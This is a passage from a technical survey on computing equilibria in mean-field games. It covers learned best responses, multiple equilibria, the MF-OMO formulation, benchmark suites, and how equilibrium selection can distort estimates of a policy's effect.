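Convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning do not generally carry over to neural networks. Fitting a network to a target for one state and action also changes its values for other states and actions, which does not happen with a table. The Bellman update combined with this fitting step may no longer be a contraction, even when the population is fixed.

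Anahtarci and colleagues prove an error bound for a more restricted approximation, fitted Q-iteration. In each round, the program chooses the function from a given class that best fits the sampled targets. The bound depends on the pseudo-dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible it is. The proof also needs smoothness, because regression controls the average squared error, while a player's best action depends on the error at particular points. On an interval of actions, an error with height h and slope at most L contributes at least about 2h³/(3L) to the total squared error. Halving the largest error can therefore require reducing the squared error by a factor of eight. The result still relies on the contraction condition for the equilibrium map.

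For fictitious play, approximate responses do limited damage in some games. Suppose the game has a concave potential with curvature at most C, and each learned response earns at most ε less than the best one. If the potential is h_k below its maximum, a step with weight w leaves a shortfall of at most

(1 − w)h_k + wε + w²C/2.

As the weights shrink, this bound approaches ε, so the errors average out instead of adding up. In monotone games without a potential, the earlier proof requires an exactly optimal response, so it does not carry over to responses that lose even a small amount of payoff. Anahtarci and colleagues cite Elie and coauthors (2019), who analyze the error in fictitious play with learned responses, but only for deterministic state dynamics.

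Light's sign rule does not depend on how the program obtains its estimates, so it also holds for a neural network whose error in F is known to be below the tolerance. Such a bound is hard to establish, and exploitability is hard to measure for the same reason. A researcher estimates exploitability by training a deviating player against the learned population, but a better-trained player might find a more profitable deviation. The estimate is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling noise.

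*Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games...* (2024) also bounds the number of samples needed to find an approximate equilibrium, without requiring contraction or monotonicity. The algorithms learn the transition model from a given class of candidates, and the results assume that the class contains the true model and that the model is Lipschitz. The results do not bound computation time. Even with a perfectly known model, computing an equilibrium under Lipschitz assumptions alone is PPAD-complete, so more data cannot remove the need for structure such as a single aggregate or monotonicity.

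## Several equilibria: finding them and comparing policies

Most of the methods described so far find one equilibrium without showing whether others exist. If there are others, the algorithm and its starting point can determine which one is found. This matters most when economists compute an equilibrium before and after a policy change, because the difference between the two results may have little to do with the policy.

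### A herd with several places to gather

In the herd model of Guo and Laurière, animals choose among n places and are safest where the others are. At date 0, each animal moves to a place of its choice. At every later date, an animal that stays at place i receives

r_i (1 − D_i²/2),

where r_i is the quality of the place and D_i is the distance between the actual population and one in which every animal stays at i. If the whole herd is at i, then D_i is zero and the reward is r_i. If the whole herd is somewhere else, D_i² is 2 and the reward is zero.

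Suppose the herd gathers at place 1. An animal anywhere else earns nothing, so its best response is to join the herd and stay, which makes gathering at place 1 an equilibrium. The same is true of place 2 if it is equally good. Guo and Laurière state this result for the places with the highest quality, but the argument works for any place with a positive r_i, because an animal that left for a better place would be alone there and earn nothing. Over ten dates, each animal in the herd earns 5 at a place of quality 0.5 and 15 at a place of quality 1.5. Exploitability is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show which equilibrium is better.

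The model violates the Lasry–Lions condition, which requires the Lasry–Lions sum to be negative. For one population gathered at i and another at j, the sum is r_i + r_j per date.

### One player's problem as a linear program

*MF-OMO* (2022) turns the search for equilibria into a minimization problem. The name stands for "mean-field occupation measure optimization". The method begins with a single player who faces a fixed population flow ρ. Her own flow d, also called her occupation measure, gives the probability d_t(x, a) that she is in state x and takes action a at date t. Her expected total reward, Σ d_t(x, a) r_t(x, a, ρ_t), is linear in d, and so are the constraints on d:

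Σ_a d_0(x, a) = s_0(x)

Σ_a d_{t+1}(y, a) = Σ_x Σ_a d_t(x, a) P_t(y | x, a, ρ_t)

Any nonnegative d that satisfies these equations comes from a policy. Dividing d_t(x, a) by the total probability of state x at date t recovers that policy. If that probability is zero, the policy in state x at date t is arbitrary. Finding a best response is therefore a linear program.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose value bounds that of the first. Here the dual looks for numbers v_t(x) that satisfy

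v_t(x) ≥ r_t(x, a, ρ_t) + Σ_y P_t(y | x, a, ρ_t) v_{t+1}(y)

for every action, and it makes the average of v_0 over the initial distribution as small as possible. Such a v is an upper bound on what the player can earn from each state onwards, and the value function solves the dual. Let the slack z_t(x, a) be the left-hand side minus the right-hand side. Then, for any feasible d and v,

Σ_x s_0(x) v_0(x) − Σ d_t(x, a) r_t(x, a, ρ_t) = Σ d_t(x, a) z_t(x, a).

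The player's reward reaches the upper bound exactly when the right-hand side is zero, that is, when she never takes an action with positive slack. This condition is called complementarity.

### Three errors that vanish together

In equilibrium, the player's flow is also the population's flow, so d = ρ. MF-OMO searches over ρ, v and z at the same time and minimizes the sum of three terms:

- Flow error: the sum of squared differences between ρ at each date and the population that the transitions produce from the previous date, including the initial condition.
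- Bellman error: the sum of squared differences between z and the slack that v and ρ imply.
- Complementarity error: the sum of ρ_t(x, a) z_t(x, a) over all dates, states and actions.

Because ρ and z are nonnegative, no term can be negative, and the sum is zero only if all three terms are zero. In that case ρ follows its own dynamics, v is a valid upper bound, and the population's policy attains it, so the policy and the population form an equilibrium. Conversely, every equilibrium gives a sum of zero if v is its value function and z the corresponding slack. This equivalence does not require contraction, monotonicity or a unique equilibrium.

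If ρ is the flow that a policy generates and v is the optimal value function against that flow, the first two errors are zero and the third, the complementarity error, equals the policy's exploitability. For example, suppose the reward for an action in a one-period herding game is the share of players who choose it. If 75 percent choose A, the optimal value is 0.75, and the slack is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. The complementarity error is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is the average gain per player from switching to the best action.

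This game also shows that the objective is not convex. Its equilibria are at shares of 0, 50 and 100 percent. A convex function that reaches its minimum at 50 and 100 percent would also reach it at 75 percent, where there is no equilibrium. More generally, the rewards and transition probabilities depend on ρ, so the objective contains products of both ρ and v with functions of ρ. Because the objective is not convex, minimization can get stuck where the objective is positive but no small step reduces it.

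We can find all equilibria in one special case, where rewards are linear in the population and transitions do not depend on it. For each date, state and action, we choose whether ρ or z is zero, and we solve a linear program for every combination of these choices. The one-period herding game has three relevant combinations (everyone chooses A, everyone chooses B, or players use both), and each gives an equilibrium. But a game with two states, two actions and six dates has 2^24 combinations, or about 17 million.

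### What gradient descent guarantees

Projected gradient descent moves (ρ, v, z) a small step in the direction that reduces the objective fastest, then projects the result onto the feasible set, so that ρ again consists of probability distributions and v and z stay within fixed bounds. Guo and Laurière give a local convergence theorem for this method. The theorem requires rewards and transition probabilities to be twice continuously differentiable in the population and to belong to a broad class that includes most functions built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.

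Under these conditions, the iterates stay near an equilibrium if the initial population flow is close enough to it and v and z start at the optimal values and slacks for that initial flow. The exploitability of the recovered policies then goes to zero. If no other equilibrium flow is nearby, the iterates converge to this one. This holds for every equilibrium, including, in principle, tipping points such as the even split in a herding game, which repeated best responses miss unless they start there.

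The theorem gives neither the size of the neighborhood nor a convergence rate, so a modeler cannot use it to choose a starting point. According to *MF-OML* (2024), the guarantee is only local because the objective is nonconvex. The paper replaces the minimization with a related problem that has globally convergent algorithms, but only for monotone games.

Guo and Laurière tested how the starting point affects the result in a herd game with five places and T = 10. Three places had quality 1.5, and the other two had random qualities between 0 and 1. For each of the three best places, they drew 20 random starting points within a given radius of the equilibrium in which the herd gathers there. From each one, they ran 400 iterations of NAdam, a gradient method with momentum and adaptive step sizes. The table shows how many runs ended closest to the intended equilibrium.

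| Radius | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 75% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 40% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 45% | 25% |

The method reduced exploitability to a thousandth of its initial value in 235 of the 240 runs, so it is good at finding some equilibrium, but it is much less reliable at finding a particular one. At a radius of 1.0, the runs reached the intended equilibrium 37 percent of the time on average, slightly more than the 33 percent expected from choosing among three at random. Even at a radius of 0.05, almost a third of the runs missed it. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers plain projected gradient descent and may require a smaller radius. The experiment also assigned each run to the nearest of three equilibria, so it does not show whether some herds gathered at one of the two worse places.

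The MF-OMO formulation can be useful even when the aim is to find just one equilibrium. In an epidemic game with 50 dates, Guo and Laurière compared mirror descent, fictitious play and prior updating with three gradient methods for solving MF-OMO, at similar running times. Only Adam, one of the gradient methods, reduced exploitability below 1 percent of its initial value. With 100 dates, all three gradient methods did. Infection in this game depends on the population, so the convergence results for monotone games do not apply.

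### Minimizing exploitability without gradients

Exploitability is zero exactly at equilibrium, so an algorithm can also minimize it directly over policies. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for stationary games with particle swarm optimization. The algorithm keeps many candidate policies and computes the exploitability of each. It then moves each candidate through the space of policies, steering it toward both the best policy that candidate has found so far and the best found by the whole swarm.

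This method requires no gradients or structural assumptions, but it has no convergence guarantee. The search also becomes harder as the number of states grows. A game with seven positions and three actions has 14 free probabilities, while a grid with 104 cells and five actions has 416. If the population affects transitions, even computing a policy's exploitability requires solving a nonlinear equation for its invariant distribution. Guo and Laurière consider the method a useful baseline for experiments.

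*Bench-MFG* compares it with fixed-point iteration, fictitious play, policy iteration, mirror descent and several variants of these. Much of the earlier literature tested each algorithm on its own examples, so a good result could reflect an easy game. The benchmark instead covers several classes of games, with test games that isolate different difficulties:

| Class | Test game | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
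| No interaction | Walk toward the better end of a line | None beyond an ordinary decision problem |
| Contraction | Stay or switch, with a prohibitive switching cost | None, since the best response never changes |
| Lasry–Lions monotone | Get close to a beach bar but avoid crowds | Best responses overshoot |
| Coordination | Choose between two bars and seek crowds | Several equilibria |
| Potential | Spread out over four connected rooms | Many states and narrow doors |
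| Cyclic | Rock-paper-scissors | Learning can go in circles |
| Population affects transitions | Choose a level of social activity in an epidemic | The decision problem itself changes each round |

The suite can also generate random games with adjustable interaction strength and form, so researchers can measure how often a method fails across many games. A method's rank in one class of games does little to predict its rank in others. Fixed-point iteration solves the contraction example immediately but can cycle in a congestion game.

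The game with two bars shows how easy it is to miscount equilibria. Magnino and colleagues state that when the attraction of crowds is strong enough, there are exactly two equilibria, with everyone at one bar or everyone at the other. But everyone can stay in one place only if movement has no random displacement, and then gathering at any of the seven positions is an equilibrium. A player who leaves the crowd loses the large reward for company and avoids at most the small penalty for being two steps from a bar.

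### How a policy comparison goes wrong

The logit herding game with c = 3λ can represent the choice between an old and a new technology. Suppose the government pays adopters a subsidy of bλ per period. If people expect a share m to adopt, the share that does adopt is

F(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 6m − b)).

This curve is S-shaped and can cross the diagonal three times. Without a subsidy, the equilibria are at 7.1, 50 and 92.9 percent. With a subsidy of b = 0.2, they are at 9.9, 39.7 and 94.7 percent. The estimated effect of the subsidy depends on how one computes the equilibrium.

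| Method | No subsidy | b = 0.2 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point iteration from 0% | 7.1% | 9.9% | +3 points |
| Fixed-point iteration from 45% | 7.1% | 94.7% | +88 points |
| Bisection on [0, 1] | 50.0% | 94.7% | +45 points |
| Fixed-point iteration from 100% | 92.9% | 94.7% | +2 points |

Every number in the two middle columns is an exact equilibrium, apart from rounding. The subsidy lowers the tipping point from 50 to 39.7 percent, so the iteration from 45 percent reaches the high equilibrium with the subsidy but the low one without it. A society already at 7.1 percent would move only to 9.9 percent if people adjusted gradually, so reporting an effect of 88 points would be misleading.

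A large jump can also be a real effect of the policy. At b = 0.415, the low equilibrium merges with the tipping point, and for larger subsidies only the high equilibrium remains. Raising b from 0.2 to 0.5 would therefore move adoption from 9.9 to 96.4 percent. One can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the old equilibrium still exists in a slightly changed form, for example by raising b in small steps and starting each computation from the previous equilibrium.

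The remaining possibility is that the computation has not converged. At b = 0.42 the only equilibrium is at 96 percent, but the curve passes very close to the diagonal near 21 percent, where the steps of fixed-point iteration from zero shrink to about 0.0008. A program that stops when a step is smaller than 0.001 would return about 20 percent, 76 percentage points below the equilibrium. The capacity model's two-cycle is another example of iteration that has not converged.

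### When the direction of the effect is certain

If a small policy change raises F(m) by ε at an equilibrium, the equilibrium moves by about ε/(1 − F′), where F′ is the slope of F at that point. When F′ is negative, the denominator exceeds one, and competition dampens the direct effect. When F′ is between zero and one, imitation amplifies the effect. When F′ is above one, the equilibrium moves in the opposite direction to the direct effect, which is why the subsidy lowers the tipping point.

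A theorem by Light gives the direction of the effect for large changes too. Suppose there is one aggregate and F is continuous. If a higher value of a parameter raises F(m), or leaves it unchanged, at every m, then the lowest equilibrium does not fall and neither does the highest. The proof needs only the sign argument behind bisection:

1. At the old highest equilibrium, the new curve is on or above the diagonal. At the upper end of the interval it is on or below the diagonal. The new curve therefore crosses the diagonal somewhere between these points, so the new highest equilibrium is at least as high as the old one.
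2. At the new lowest equilibrium, the old curve is on or below the diagonal. At the lower end of the interval it is on or above the diagonal. The old curve therefore has an equilibrium no higher than the new lowest one.

The theorem does not require F to be monotone in m, so it is more general than comparisons based on strategic complementarity, which require the equilibrium map to be increasing. *Multiple equilibria in mean-field game models for large oligopolies with strategic complementarities* (2024) uses strategic complementarity to compare the lowest and highest equilibria of oligopoly models. In two of its examples, the highest equilibrium also gives the highest reward.

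Light's theorem doesn't cover equilibria between the highest and the lowest, and it doesn't rule out a move from the highest to the lowest. In the technology example, adoption could fall from 92.9 to 9.9 percent after the subsidy, even though both the highest and lowest equilibria rise.

Using the theorem requires showing that F rises at every m. Light does this for industry models with unlimited capacity or quality levels and continuous investment. He assumes that depreciation has a probability above one half, investment costs are convex, and each further level raises profit by at least as much as the one before. If a parameter change raises the return to being at a higher level, firms at every level invest at least as much for a given m, which shifts the invariant distribution and the aggregate upward. In the capacity model, the lowest and highest equilibrium averages therefore rise with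 the demand intercept and with firms' patience, and fall when the price reacts more strongly to output. His computed averages of 6.80, 8.73 and 10.12 for demand intercepts of 45, 50 and 55 agree with this, although the program uses only 40 capacity levels and a grid of investments.

Light describes his result as similar in spirit to Acemoglu and Jensen's *Robust Comparative Statics in Large Dynamic Economies* (2015), which also studies players who respond to an aggregate. Light and Weintraub (2019), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, point out that Acemoglu and Jensen's model has more specific dynamics and does not cover investments with random outcomes, which are standard in industry models.

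Light and Weintraub compare policies by first proving that there is only one equilibrium. Their main condition is that a player is less likely to reach a higher state when the other players' states are higher, and more likely when her own current state is higher. With one aggregate, this condition gives uniqueness because a higher conjecture generates a lower population, so F is decreasing and can cross the diagonal only once. The prediction then applies to the single equilibrium instead of the two extreme ones.

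This conclusion is stronger, but it doesn't cover games like the technology example, where F is increasing. The condition also concerns optimal behavior, so one has to derive it for each model. Light and Weintraub do so for several models of competition in quality, capacity and advertising. In savings models, the condition requires households to save less when others save more. This holds only under certain conditions, and it fails in Walsh and Young's savings economies with three equilibria.

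### Fees in an online marketplace

When theory does not give the direction or size of an effect, economists have to compute it. Light studies a platform that hosts the retailers of the inventory model. The platform collects their storage costs h as a fee and takes a share 1 − τ of their sales revenue as a transaction fee. He computes the platform's equilibrium revenue for all 65 combinations of five values of τ from 0.3 to 0.7 and thirteen storage fees from 0 to 12.

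Platform revenue was generally highest when the transaction fee was high and storage was relatively cheap. Cheap storage leads retailers to hold more stock, so they run out less often and the platform earns the transaction fee on more sales. The pattern held when Light raised the cost of a shortage from 2 to 10 or the price from 30 to 50.

The result about storage is more convincing than the one about the transaction fee. The model has a fixed population of retailers who cannot leave for another platform. A platform that took 70 percent of sales would probably lose sellers and earn less than the model predicts. The calculation also leaves out the platform's own cost of storing goods.

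### Drivers who wait for long trips

Light's ridesharing model illustrates several of these points. An available driver receives no request with probability m, the share of drivers who are available. Otherwise she is offered a trip of one, two or three periods, each with equal probability, and can accept it or keep waiting. The short and medium trips pay 1 and 1.3, and the long one pays either 5 or 10. The two long-trip payoffs loosely represent different ways of raising fares at busy times, since multiplying every fare favors long trips more than adding a fixed bonus does.

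When the long trip pays 5, drivers accept every request. For each period of waiting, a driver then spends 2(1 − m) periods on trips on average, so

F(m) = 1 / (1 + 2(1 − m)),

and half of the drivers are available in equilibrium. When the long trip pays 10, Light finds that drivers reject some medium trips in order to remain available for a long one. If they rejected all medium trips, the available share would be three quarters, and with his parameters the equilibrium is very close to that. An available driver's chance of receiving a request falls from 50 to about 25 percent. The number of completed trips falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.125 per driver and period. Paying more for long trips thus leaves more drivers idle and fewer riders served.

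The equation F(m) = m also has a solution at m = 1. If all drivers are available, none has any chance of a request in the model, so they all remain available. This solution is an artifact of the formula for requests, but it is an exact equilibrium, with zero residual and zero exploitability. A program that tests the ends of the interval first and accepts any zero would report it. The higher payoff makes drivers at least as selective at every m, so it never lowers F. As Light's theorem predicts, the lowest equilibrium rises, from one half to about three quarters, while the highest stays at 1.

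### Checks to publish with a computed equilibrium

Every computed equilibrium should be reported with its residual m − F(m), which immediately reveals a two-cycle. The residual is only as reliable as the computed F(m), so the errors in the Bellman equation and the invariant distribution should be reported too. Light reports that both errors are below 10⁻⁹ for the capacity model. A small residual does not prove that an equilibrium is close, as the technology example with b = 0.42 shows. Repeating that computation with a tolerance a hundred times smaller would reveal the problem, because the iteration would continue past 21 percent.

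Exploitability measures how much the error matters to the players, and is easiest to interpret as a share of their total payoff. Many papers divide it by its value at the start of the computation, which makes a result look better if the starting policy was bad. Users of MF-OMO should compute exploitability separately for the final policy. Guo and Laurière prove that low exploitability implies a low value of the objective for suitable v and z, but this does not by itself show that a low value of the objective implies low exploitability.

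Running the computation from several starting points helps detect other equilibria, provided the paper reports how they were chosen and where each run ended. If 5 percent of random starts lead to a particular equilibrium, the chance of missing it is 36 percent with 20 starts and 5 percent with 60. When comparing two policies, it also helps to start the computation for each policy from the other policy's equilibrium. If the two directions give different pairs of equilibria, at least one policy has more than one equilibrium.

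If there is only one aggregate, a scan of F is more informative than random starts. In the capacity model, computing F at intervals of 0.1 from 0 to 39 would take about 40 seconds. If F is continuous, there is an equilibrium wherever the residual changes sign, whatever the slope there. A scan can miss two equilibria between neighboring grid points. If F changes by at most K per unit of m and the grid step is h, a residual larger than (1 + K)h/2 in absolute value rules out any equilibrium within half a step of that point. Plotting the curves for both policies in one figure shows which equilibria appear or disappear, and whether one curve lies above the other everywhere. If one does, Light's theorem gives the direction in which the lowest and highest equilibria move.
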